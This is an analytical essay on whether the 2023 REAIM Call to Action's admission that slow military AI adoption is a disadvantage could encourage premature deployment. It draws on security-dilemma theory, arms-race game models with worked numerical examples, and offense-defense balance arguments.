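# Safety Declarations on Military AI That Admit Slow Adoption Is a Disadvantage

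## The 2023 sentence and the ideas needed to judge it

In paragraph 8 of the *REAIM Call to Action*, which the Government of the Netherlands published in February 2023, governments acknowledge that "failure to adopt AI in a timely manner may result in a military ...". In the same sentence, they say that armed forces may cause unintended harm if they adopt AI too early, without enough research, testing and assurance (evidence that a system will behave as it should). They see a need to exchange more of the lessons they have learned about mitigating risk.

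REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in The Hague that month. The Dutch foreign and defense ministries organized the first one, and South Korea co-hosted it. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands in *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported for Reuters that more than 60 states endorsed the call, while Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, wrote of over 50, including the United States, China, France, Germany and Japan. Israel attended but did not sign. The organizers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. The United States and China therefore endorsed the same admission, but neither endorsed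 the outcome of the third summit in 2026, according to CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

The Call to Action is not binding. In most of its 25 numbered paragraphs, the signatories "recognize", "stress", "invite" or "encourage". Their firmest promises are to work to ensure that humans remain responsible for decisions when using military AI, and to continue their discussions. They affirm the importance of safeguards and human oversight, and they invite states to write national strategies. They set no test that a system must pass before a military fields it, no limit on what a state may deploy or when, and no way for states to check on one another. Teeratanabodee thought the governments should have agreed on something trackable, such as national roadmaps that they could review at the next summit.

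Paragraph 8 is similarly vague. It does not define "timely" or "premature", so each government decides for itself which adoption is timely and which is premature. The remedy, sharing lessons about risk, may make early adoption less harmful, but it gives generals no less reason to fear that a rival will adopt first.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the trap in which such fears feed on one another the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries about attack or domination and gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and a competition for power begins. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other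 states less safe. Window bars protect a house without threatening anyone but burglars, but a navy large enough to protect British shipping could also raid other countries' coasts or cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

In a 1903 British army memorandum that Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia could also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage; if only Russia did, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up neither better nor worse off. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, building was to Britain's advantage. If a Russian officer had reasoned the same way, both empires would have paid for railways that made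 neither of them safer.

Nicholson left out a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds. Jervis remarks that the omission strongly biased the analysis. Paragraph 8 has a similar gap. Its signatories mention the dangers of moving too slowly and of moving too early, but not the outcome in which they all wait until the tests are finished.

The incentive in Nicholson's memorandum is adoption pressure, the incentive to field a technology sooner because a rival may field it first. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, described the same pressure in AI, writing that the Pentagon must accelerate its adoption of responsible AI or Washington could lose its military superiority (Flournoy 2023). The strength of the pressure depends on what a state stands to lose by coming second. Jervis argued that states that can survive a rival's head start can wait and see what the rival does. American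 opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet head start, while the program's advocates thought a Soviet lead would all but guarantee catastrophe.

One danger of adoption pressure is premature deployment, which means fielding a system before it has had the testing that its own developers or users would normally require. The standard is each military's usual practice, since the Call to Action sets no common one. An army that finishes a year sooner by hiring more testers has not deployed prematurely, because it has skipped no tests. If it instead keeps the same testers and cancels the last trial, the deployment is premature even if the system turns out to work.

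### Agreements about accidents and agreements about weapons

Rivals who feel this pressure can make two broad kinds of agreement. Arms control limits the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons, for example by capping missile launchers. Risk-reduction agreements, such as one setting up a hotline between two capitals, aim to prevent accidents, miscalculation or unintended harm, and may not limit weapons at all.

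Diplomats use these terms more loosely. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reviewed a decade of official proposals and found that states share no common understanding of what nuclear risk reduction includes. Some governments treat it as a narrow set of tools within arms control. Others include nuclear-weapon-free zones and the governance of new technology. The French research institute Ifri (2021) defined strategic risk reduction as measures that make nuclear use less likely through better communication, predictability and restraint. An older UNIDIR handbook, *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), covers limits on arms and confidence-building in separate parts. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as advance notice of an exercise, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret.

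The distinction is worth keeping, even though the terms are used loosely, because the two kinds of agreement address different fears. If a rival accepts a verified limit on deployment, a state has less reason to hurry. An agreement to share safety lessons may make the state's systems fail less often, but it doesn't stop the rival from fielding its own first. Paragraph 8 has the aim of a risk-reduction agreement and uses a confidence-building method, the exchange of lessons, but it contains no arms control.

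Critics of modest agreements worry that they crowd out stronger ones. Opatowski records that some states see nuclear risk reduction as a possible distraction from disarmament, or a substitute for it. At The Hague, Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint about a separate American proposal on military AI and urged the United States to start negotiating binding law. But according to *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from VCDNP, a Vienna research center on disarmament and non-proliferation, nuclear risk-reduction measures and arms control agreements developed in parallel, and the measures often enabled the agreements.

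### How one sentence could change what states do

Paragraph 8 probably told the two leading powers nothing new. In the summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the US Department of Defense described Chinese and Russian investment in military AI as a threat to American advantages, and warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with systems irrelevant to its defense. It also promised new methods of testing and verification, and noted that new technology brings new kinds of brittleness and error. The Pentagon had thus already made both points in Paragraph 8. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* found a similar worry in China's 2019 defense white paper, in which the Chinese military judged that it still lagged far behind the world's leading forces and that failing to adapt could put it at a dangerous disadvantage. A small state with no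 military AI program may have learned more, if only that the United States and China had put their names to the same warning.

A joint declaration of a belief that every government already holds can still have new effects, because it changes what each government expects of the others. Jervis illustrated the danger with hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. If one hunter voices doubts about his companions, they fear that he will leave and become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to leave. Researchers have used formal models of arms races to work out when such a loop takes hold. From the hunters' problem, Jervis concluded that a state that wants cooperation should understate what it would lose if others took advantage of its restraint. The signatories of Paragraph 8 did nearly the reverse by announcing that a state may lose its military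 position through restraint.

Shared expectations can also work in favor of restraint. Jervis thought the dilemma was much stronger among leaders who do not understand it. Such leaders assume that everyone can see their weapons are defensive, so they take any objection as proof of hostile intent. The scholars who first described the problem disagreed about whether leaders could learn to understand it. Herbert Butterfield, a British historian who developed a very similar concept at the same time as Herz, did not think statesmen could overcome their mutual suspicion. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Herz thought two adversaries could come to recognize that what each took for hostility was a defensive response to its own behavior.

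Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, side with Herz on this point. Their example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who began to understand how Soviet forces frightened the West and offered to eliminate the most threatening of them. Booth and Wheeler call this capacity "security dilemma sensibility", and it includes seeing the fear that one's own actions provoke. Paragraph 8 falls well short of this. Its signatories admit that they are afraid of falling behind, but not that their own programs might frighten anyone else, and they offer to give nothing up. A rival who reads it learns that the signatories feel pressure to adopt AI, which gives the rival as much reason to speed up as to relax. Even real sensitivity to a rival's fears carries a risk, since a government may extend it to a state that means to attack. Jervis thought British leaders made that mistake with Hitler.

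Officials could also use the sentence as a justification, whatever they or their rivals believe. Someone in a defense ministry who wants to skip a trial can point out that dozens of governments, including the enemy's, have agreed that slow adoption is a disadvantage. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, made a related criticism of the whole document to Sterling: states may develop military AI however they like, so long as they can call it "responsible". Pentagon officials cited rivals in a similar way in a later AI strategy, supporting their case for speed by noting that China and other competitors had widely communicated their intention to field AI for military advantage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI*. However, the quoted passage refers to competitors' statements in general and does not mention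 the Call to Action. A test director can also answer with the second half of Paragraph 8, and because the signatories agreed on no threshold, the text provides no way to decide which official is right.

It is also possible that Paragraph 8 changed nothing and only recorded what its signatories already believed. The statements from 2018 and 2019 suggest this, as does Sterling's report that the United States and other powerful countries had been reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI for fear of losing ground to rivals. If so, that fear was already preventing binding rules before diplomats wrote it into Paragraph 8.

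That possibility means that if governments speed up after admitting they feel pressure to, the admission may not be the reason. A strong enough fear of falling behind would produce both the admission and the haste. Better evidence would be a decision that someone linked to the admission at the time, such as a trial that officials cancelled because of it or a program that a rival brought forward after reading it.

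### Three questions for each case

Governments admitted the pressure to arm long before anyone worried about AI, and some then armed faster while others held back. Three questions make those cases comparable with Paragraph 8.

1. Who admitted the pressure? A state that is behind has different reasons to speak than one that is ahead, and a joint statement by rivals gives each of them different information from a speech that one government makes to its own legislature.

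2. What limits or checks came with the admission? Jervis expected inspection to ease the dilemma where each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later ones. An admission that arrives with a ceiling on weapons and a way to verify it gives a rival something to rely on besides the words.

3. What then happened to deployment and to testing? The two can move separately. A government may field a system sooner and test it fully, or slow its purchases and still send untested equipment to its troops. The pace before the admission matters as much as the pace after it, since a program that was already accelerating needed no declaration to push it.

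## What arms race models predict when states admit the pressure

Mutual fear, like that among the stag hunters, can die out after a few desertions or spread until everyone has deserted. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) uses a game to show when each outcome occurs. With example numbers, the game also shows how an admission like Paragraph 8 could push governments toward either one.

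### The arms race game

Two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a state c. A state that builds alone gains m (μ in the paper), the value of having the more advanced weapon. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses d, the harm from having the weaker arsenal. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each still bears the cost c.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
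|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | −c | m − c |
| **State holds back** | −d | 0 |

The cost c includes money and the value of whatever else a leader would rather do with the resources. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a lower c. Each government knows its own c but has to guess its rival's. Both know everything else about the game, including how likely each level of cost is.

Suppose a government thinks its rival will build with probability p. Building costs c and gains m if the rival holds back, so the expected payoff is (1 − p)m − c. Holding back loses d if the rival builds, so the expected payoff is −pd. The government therefore builds if c is at most (1 − p)m + pd. If it is sure the rival will hold back, it builds only if c is at most m. If d exceeds m, the threshold rises with p, and governments with higher costs start to build too.

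A few governments have a cost c below m and build regardless of what they expect others to do. These committed armers may be very rare, but the small chance of facing one is enough to make a government whose cost is just above m build as well. Governments with slightly higher costs then have two groups to worry about, so they build too, and the fear spreads to governments with still higher costs.

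Whether the spread ever stops depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. The condition holds if, for every cost level c, the share of governments with costs at or below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. Both states then arm with certainty, even if only one government in a million is a committed armer, and even though every government would have preferred mutual restraint. If low-cost governments are rare enough, the condition fails and the spread can stop partway. The spread also cannot start if one side's cost is public knowledge, because the race requires distrust on both sides.

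### A worked example

Suppose c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and m is 0.05, so 5% of governments are committed armers. The share of governments with costs below any cutoff then equals the cutoff. The spread stops at the cutoff x where x = (1 − x)(0.05) + xd, or x = 0.05 / (1.05 − d).

When d is 0.8, the 5% of governments that will certainly arm frighten those with costs up to about 0.09 into arming, which in turn frightens governments with costs up to about 0.12 into doing the same. The steps get smaller and stop at a cost of 0.2, or at a third if d is 0.9. If d is 1.0, they continue until every government has armed.

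If d stays at 1.0 and every government's cost rises by 0.1, the lowest possible cost is 0.1. That is more than the gain from arming alone, so there are no committed armers left and nobody arms. This holds even if every government starts out expecting all the others to arm. Only 90% then find arming worthwhile; if they expect 90% to arm, about 80% do, and the share keeps falling to zero. Adding only 0.025 to the cost leaves half of governments arming.

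| Range of costs | d | Share of governments that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.025 to 1.025 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 to 1.1 | 1.0 | 0% |

The 2004 paper assumes that d is higher than any government's cost, so even the most reluctant government would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* later allowed for governments so reluctant that they never arm, and most rows in the table belong to that version.

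In this game, one can read Paragraph 8's warning that slow adoption may bring military disadvantage as a claim about d, and its warning that premature adoption may cause harm as a claim about the cost, c. Suppose governments believed d was 0.9 and the declaration persuaded them that it was 1.0. The share of governments that arm would rise from a third to 100%. But if the declaration also persuaded them that c was about 0.033 higher, only a third would arm, as before. If they came to believe c was higher still, fewer governments would arm than without the declaration.

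This reading is only an illustration. Nobody has measured d or c for military AI, and the diplomats who drafted Paragraph 8 were not estimating them. The harm from a badly tested system may fall on foreign civilians, which would barely change c for a government that does not care about them. The game also does not let states choose between building a tested system and an untested one, so an increase in c discourages both.

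### What talk can and cannot do

The example assumes that governments believe what they read. Signing Paragraph 8 required almost no sacrifice from a government and didn't bind it to anything, so it is close to what game theorists call cheap talk. Governments have an obvious reason to ignore cheap talk about weapons. Every government, peaceful or aggressive, prefers an unarmed rival, so all of them should say whatever is most reassuring.

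Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. They divide governments by cost into three groups. Very tough governments have the lowest costs and include all the committed armers, fairly tough ones fall in between, and normal ones are the great majority when m is small. Before deciding whether to build, each government announces "Dove" or "Hawk". Normal and very tough governments say Dove, and fairly tough ones say Hawk. If both sides say Hawk, neither builds, because each has learned that the other is not a committed armer. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal governments hold back and very tough ones build.

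No government gains by changing its message. A very tough government says Dove because it hopes to arm alone against a trusting rival. A normal government says Dove because saying Hawk would lead it into more arms races. A fairly tough government mainly wants to match its rival, and it doesn't want to hold back against one that says Dove but plans to arm. It says Hawk, which gives up some chance of peace but lets it know for certain what the rival will do next.

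Talk helps because it separates the fairly tough governments from the doves. Without talk, fear of the committed armers spreads through the fairly tough governments to everyone else. With talk, a normal government that hears Dove faces either another normal government or a very tough one, and if very tough ones are rare, it will risk not arming. With costs spread from 0 to 1, m (the share of committed armers) at 0.05 and d at 1.1, every government arms if nobody talks. Solving the paper's equations for the same numbers gives an outcome with talk in which a government arms about 44% of the time. If m is 0.005, or one government in 200, the figure is about 20%, and it approaches zero as m does.

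Baliga and Sjöström show that some trusting governments will still unavoidably be cheated, since a government committed to arming will never reveal that it is. There is also always an outcome in which everyone ignores the messages and arms. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, reached a related conclusion about crises. Statements alone can change how adversaries see each other's intentions when a threatened state has options beyond choosing whether to back down, such as building arms or realigning its alliances.

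Talk is useful in the 2004 game because different kinds of government say different things, but more than fifty governments endorsed the same wording in paragraph 8. If a government determined to arm would sign as readily as a cautious one, a rival can't use signatures to tell them apart and has no reason to revise its estimate of p. A refusal to sign might reveal more, but only if some kinds of government are more likely to refuse than others.

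It also matters what governments are unsure about. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, they are unsure of each other's costs. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) studied governments that are unsure whether weapons technology favors the attacker or the defender. If it favors the attacker, each country does best by defecting whatever the other does, but if it favors the defender, each would cooperate as long as the other did. Each country gets its own slightly inaccurate estimate of which situation it is in. Acharya and Ramsay prove that under their assumptions neither country ever cooperates, however strongly its estimate suggests that weapons favor the defender. A country can be certain that mutual cooperation would pay off, and certain that its rival is certain of this too. But it may still doubt whether the rival knows how certain it is, or have a similar doubt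 at a later step in this reasoning, and the risk of defection there makes defection the better choice at every earlier step.

Talk had much less effect in this setting. When only one country could send a message, chosen from a finite list, talk did not change the outcome. When both countries could send one of two messages, Acharya and Ramsay found conditions under which cooperation still never happened. They do not claim that talk fails in every such game. Still, the results are discouraging for military AI, because governments are unsure how badly their rivals want it and how much it will benefit whoever has it.

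### Public messages that provoke

Baliga and Sjöström's later paper extends their arms race game with a player who wants conflict. This player is an extremist in country A who wants A to arm and knows A's true cost of arming, but can only make public statements. The paper's examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 and Pakistan's intelligence agency.

The provocateur speaks only when A's government is wavering, meaning that it would hold back if left alone but will arm if it expects country B to. B infers from the provocation that A is about to arm, and arms unless its own costs are very high. A expects this and arms too, so each side is right to fear the other. The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B can infer from it that A is not one of the waverers, who would have held back, and so A looks more dangerous than before. Every kind of government in both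 countries would be better off without the provocateur.

A pacifist has no such influence in this game. Everyone knows a pacifist would always send the calming message, so it carries no information. The roles reverse only if arming by one side makes the other back down, which requires m to exceed d.

Neither government can trust an agreement to ignore provocations, because each wants the other to be peaceful whatever its own plans are. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who doesn't react may look weak, and they suggest that Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly for that reason.

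The governments that signed Paragraph 8 make the decisions themselves, so they are not provocateurs in this sense. An official or weapons contractor would fit better if they wanted systems fielded faster and foreign governments believed they had inside knowledge. Such a person could quote the warning about slow adoption in a speech. But the speaker's supposed inside knowledge would be what alarmed the rival, so a different quotation would work just as well.

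### Races in which governments can cut testing

Premature deployment is a choice about safety, so it needs a different kind of model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states, each of which has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety. Each unit of safety reduces a state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at less than 1, with that value falling as enmity between the states increases.

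The models' predictions depend heavily on decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. If luck mostly decides the race, skimping on safety gains little and both states stay careful, but if the slightest lead wins, both have a strong reason to skimp.

Making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk of disaster. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead has little need to hurry, but states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. The reduction in competition matters more when the race has low or moderate decisiveness, so openness lowers the risk there, but it raises the risk in a highly decisive race between hostile states. In one simulation with strong enmity, openness began to raise the risk at a decisiveness of about 6, on a scale where 0 means that effort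 has no effect on who wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but the Soviet Union kept its real numbers secret. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible disclosure might have prevented the buildup. In the second case, the Soviets publicly demonstrated their progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and they turned out to be only slightly ahead. Eisenhower, who had given speed in the American satellite program a low priority, reversed course, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both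 cases were picked to fit the model, so they don't test it.

Paragraph 8 disclosed nobody's capabilities, but it could still affect a race of this kind if governments took the warning about slow adoption to mean that small leads are decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk needlessly. If the hype is right, the race is decisive and the danger is greater still. The warning about premature adoption works the other way, because in the model states never spend less on safety when they think a disaster would be worse, and may spend more. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

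Which state cuts corners depends partly on who is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time and must decide when to deploy it. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better, or it can wait. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. In that case the danger to both falls once the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without gambling. A declaration that losing the race is damaging would do the most harm if a capable, hostile laggard believed it.

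Stafford and colleagues also describe risk compensation, which complicates the exchange of safety lessons that Paragraph 8 proposes. When states are holding back their riskiest systems because they are too dangerous, making those systems somewhat safer can persuade states to field them, and the extra deployments can cancel or outweigh the gain in safety. For example, a military that is holding back an autonomous weapon because it fails too often may field it after learning how to halve the failure rate. If the military is already fielding the weapon despite its failures, the same lesson saves lives.

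Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep to the pact out of self-interest, without an enforcer, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only for certain sizes of gap between them. Paragraph 8 contains an offer to share but no request that anyone abstain from anything in return.

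### When a shared catastrophe makes restraint selfish

In both race models above, a shared disaster is at least as bad for a state as losing to its rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad a shared disaster would have to be before a pause served each state's own interest. They study superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and the result falls into one of four "strategic worlds".

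In Preemption, both states race, even if they recognize that the race will probably end in ruin. In Trust, each would pause if the other did, but neither wants to pause alone. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard uses the pause to race past it.

Which world the states are in depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be. For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give Preemption if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. They give Trust from there up to about 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony above that. A smaller prize for winning or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

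These figures depend on an assumed 15% chance that a state that races and wins will cause a catastrophe. The 15% is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. But the surveys were about the arrival of advanced AI in general, not the danger added by racing, and in the model a pause carries no risk. Reducing the assumed risk from racing to 5% raises the lower threshold from about 1.6 to about 2.9 under the same formula, which makes restraint harder to reach.

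The result applies poorly to most military AI. A drone that misidentifies its target can kill the wrong people, and possibly start a war, but it doesn't usually threaten to ruin the state that launched it. For such systems the shared harm is low and the model points to Preemption. AI that touches nuclear command could be different, since a mistake there might destroy both sides. Roussel and colleagues also treat public warnings as evidence that governments' views are changing, citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Paragraph 8's phrase, "unintended harm," is much milder.

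### Costly signals and unknowable intentions

If words do so little to reassure a rival, a peaceful government needs some other way to do it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed the costly signal, an act too risky for a state with hostile intentions to imitate. Trustworthy states can send such signals because they are more willing to take risks for peace, according to the summary of his argument in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025). Acharya and Ramsay report that Kydd showed in a later book that costly signals can reduce distrust to a manageable level even when it starts out very high.

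In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, reassurance makes conflict less likely to break out only when it requires a moderate sacrifice. Hostile groups copy a reassurance that requires too little, and nobody offers one that requires too much. A successful reassurance that becomes public can lead to lasting peace between the two sides, but a public failure can lead to lasting distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend private channels unless the public is ready to build on a single success.

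Paragraph 8 is a public statement that requires no sacrifice from the governments making it. A government would send a costly signal if it postponed a promising system until the system had passed its trials and let its rival confirm the delay.

John Mearsheimer, the best-known of the "offensive realists", doubts that signals can ever make one state sure of another's intentions. In his view, even a government that is peaceful today may later be replaced. Fear of each other's intentions can therefore keep two states from cooperating even when both want only security. Booth and Wheeler are more hopeful about leaders who learn to recognize the fear they cause in others.

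The formal models only partly support Booth and Wheeler. Jervis thought that the spiral persists partly because leaders don't understand it, but in Baliga and Sjöström's game they understand it perfectly. Every government knows that its rival may arm out of fear alone, and they all still arm when the multiplier condition holds. In Acharya and Ramsay's game, two countries can each be certain that the other is trustworthy and still fail to cooperate. Understanding a rival's fear is therefore not enough, because the rival also has to become less worried about what the other side will do. Even in Booth and Wheeler's own example, Gorbachev sent a costly signal by offering to give up forces, and he used his understanding to choose which ones.

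Mearsheimer's argument also has a gap, because a state does not need to be certain in order to hold back. In the worked example, a government with a cost of 0.5 and a d of 1 holds back as long as it thinks the chance of its rival arming is below about 47%, so it can have considerable doubt about its rival's intentions and still hold back. If d is 10, it holds back only when the chance is below 5%, and no gesture may be convincing enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a state stands to lose by guessing wrong. Kydd's signals could work if a late start in military AI would mean a few bad years of procurement, but Mearsheimer's pessimism is hard to answer if it would mean defeat.

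### Acceleration, restraint or no effect

In these models, an admission of pressure speeds up arming if it makes governments think that falling behind is worse than they had believed, or makes them expect rivals to think so. The size of the effect depends on the starting point. In the worked example, raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the share of governments that arm from 9% to 11%, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the share from 33% to 100%. Rivals cut testing most when they are hostile, believe that a small lead will decide the race, and either know that they are close or include a laggard that could still catch up.

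The admission can produce restraint only if the warning about premature adoption persuades the governments keenest to arm. In the example with d at 1.0, persuading the 5% who arm regardless would make mutual restraint possible, though not certain, since governments that expected the worst could still all arm. Restraint is more likely if the harm would fall on both rivals, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, or if the admission comes with a limit that each side can check.

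A declaration that admits the pressure may have no effect, for several reasons. Governments may already have believed both warnings. Every kind of government may sign, so that signing reveals nothing. Or d may be so high that everyone is arming anyway. The race may also not depend on doubts about intentions. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* describes a feedback loop in which each state arms to deter the other, and the expense makes the status quo less attractive, which gives both more reason to arm. Reassurance does not reduce that expense.

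Arms race models most likely predict no effect on the United States and China. Both were already worried about falling behind, and a text without limits or inspections gave neither a reason to trust the other more. Acceleration is more plausible among smaller states that didn't already know slow adoption was a disadvantage.

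## Does military AI reward the attacker or the early adopter?

In the arms race game, much depends on d, what a state loses by holding back while its rival builds. A technology can benefit whoever fields it first without making attack any easier. Scholars of war have long judged the danger of falling behind by whether weapons make it easier to attack or to defend, and many writers now apply the same test to AI, but Paragraph 8 is about fielding AI in time.

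### Jervis's four combinations

Jervis defines offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, arms races tend to die down, because each side can answer a buildup with a smaller one. The second question, which matters most in a crisis, is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to absorb an attack.

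Jervis then asked whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fort cannot cross a border, so a neighbor that spends its money on forts is probably not about to invade, although Hitler also built forts. The answers to his two questions combine to give four possible situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races are likely. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and feel tempted to strike first. | States still alarm one another, but each can be safe with moderate forces and can take its time to respond. |
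| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can buy defensive weapons and watch for warning signs, but defense is expensive and aggression may pay. | Peaceful states have little reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War resembled the top left of the table and that most periods of history belonged in the top right. He thought Europe could have been in the bottom right in the early 1900s if its leaders had understood how strongly trenches and machine guns favored defense. Instead, they expected attacks to win quickly and armed and mobilized accordingly.

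### Why software is hard to classify and count

Military AI mostly belongs in the top row, where offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart. A program that recognizes tanks in a video feed can guide an attack drone or warn a village that tanks are coming. A program that finds flaws in code can help engineers repair them or break in. Jervis's clearest mark of a defensive weapon was that it could not move, and that test still works for hardware. A gun bolted to the roof of a power station is defensive whatever software aims it, but its owner can copy much of that software onto a drone.

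Inspectors would also struggle to count or measure the software. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that inspectors have no such instrument for AI. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

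Governments may therefore misjudge who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two rivals could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

Governments can count some of the hardware. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and that large data centers are easy to see. But he doubts that anyone could tell from outside signals alone whether a data center was doing civilian or military work. Governments would learn even less about a small program running on a drone by counting chips.

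### Attacking and adopting first are different advantages

People often claim both that AI favors attackers and that it favors whoever fields it first, but either claim can be true without the other. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, writes in the Perry World House collection that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Azerbaijan was attacking and Ukraine was defending, so in his account drones helped early adopters in both roles.

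Paragraph 8 makes only the claim about early adopters, which could be true in any of Jervis's four situations.

The two claims are still connected. A state that falls behind may lose a war before it can catch up if attack is easy, but if defense is strong, it can watch its rival's experiments and copy what works. An offensive advantage therefore raises d, although d can also be high without one.

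Suppose two hostile neighbors each have 100 attack drones, and a company offers each of them a fixed, AI-aimed gun that shoots down nine out of ten drones. If only one side buys the gun, the buyer can still land 100 hits and will suffer only 10 in return. The other side's threat to retaliate is now much weaker, so it has to hurry to buy the gun too, even though the gun cannot attack anyone. Once both have it, each can land only 10 hits, and both are safer than they were at the start.

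The danger arises in the months after one government buys a defensive weapon and before its rival does. A government in a hurry to catch up might install an anti-drone gun before finishing the trials that show whether the gun can tell a drone from a passenger plane. Missile defense created similar pressure during the Cold War, but not every defensive system does. If one army buys software that diagnoses wounded soldiers, a rival may want it too but has little new reason to rush.

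### Cyber operations

The balance between attack and defense can also change as both sides invest more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures the ease of attack by dividing the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the ratio is one third.

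In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and software attacks, the ratio rises at first and later falls as both sides spend more. Some earlier definitions treated it as fixed, so that $6 million would always overcome $2 million. When both sides spend little, extra spending mostly helps the attacker reach places the defender has left uncovered. When both spend a lot, the defender covers nearly everything. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in 1940 by going through Belgium. France had left the Belgian border uncovered partly because of the cost, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice as much to spend.

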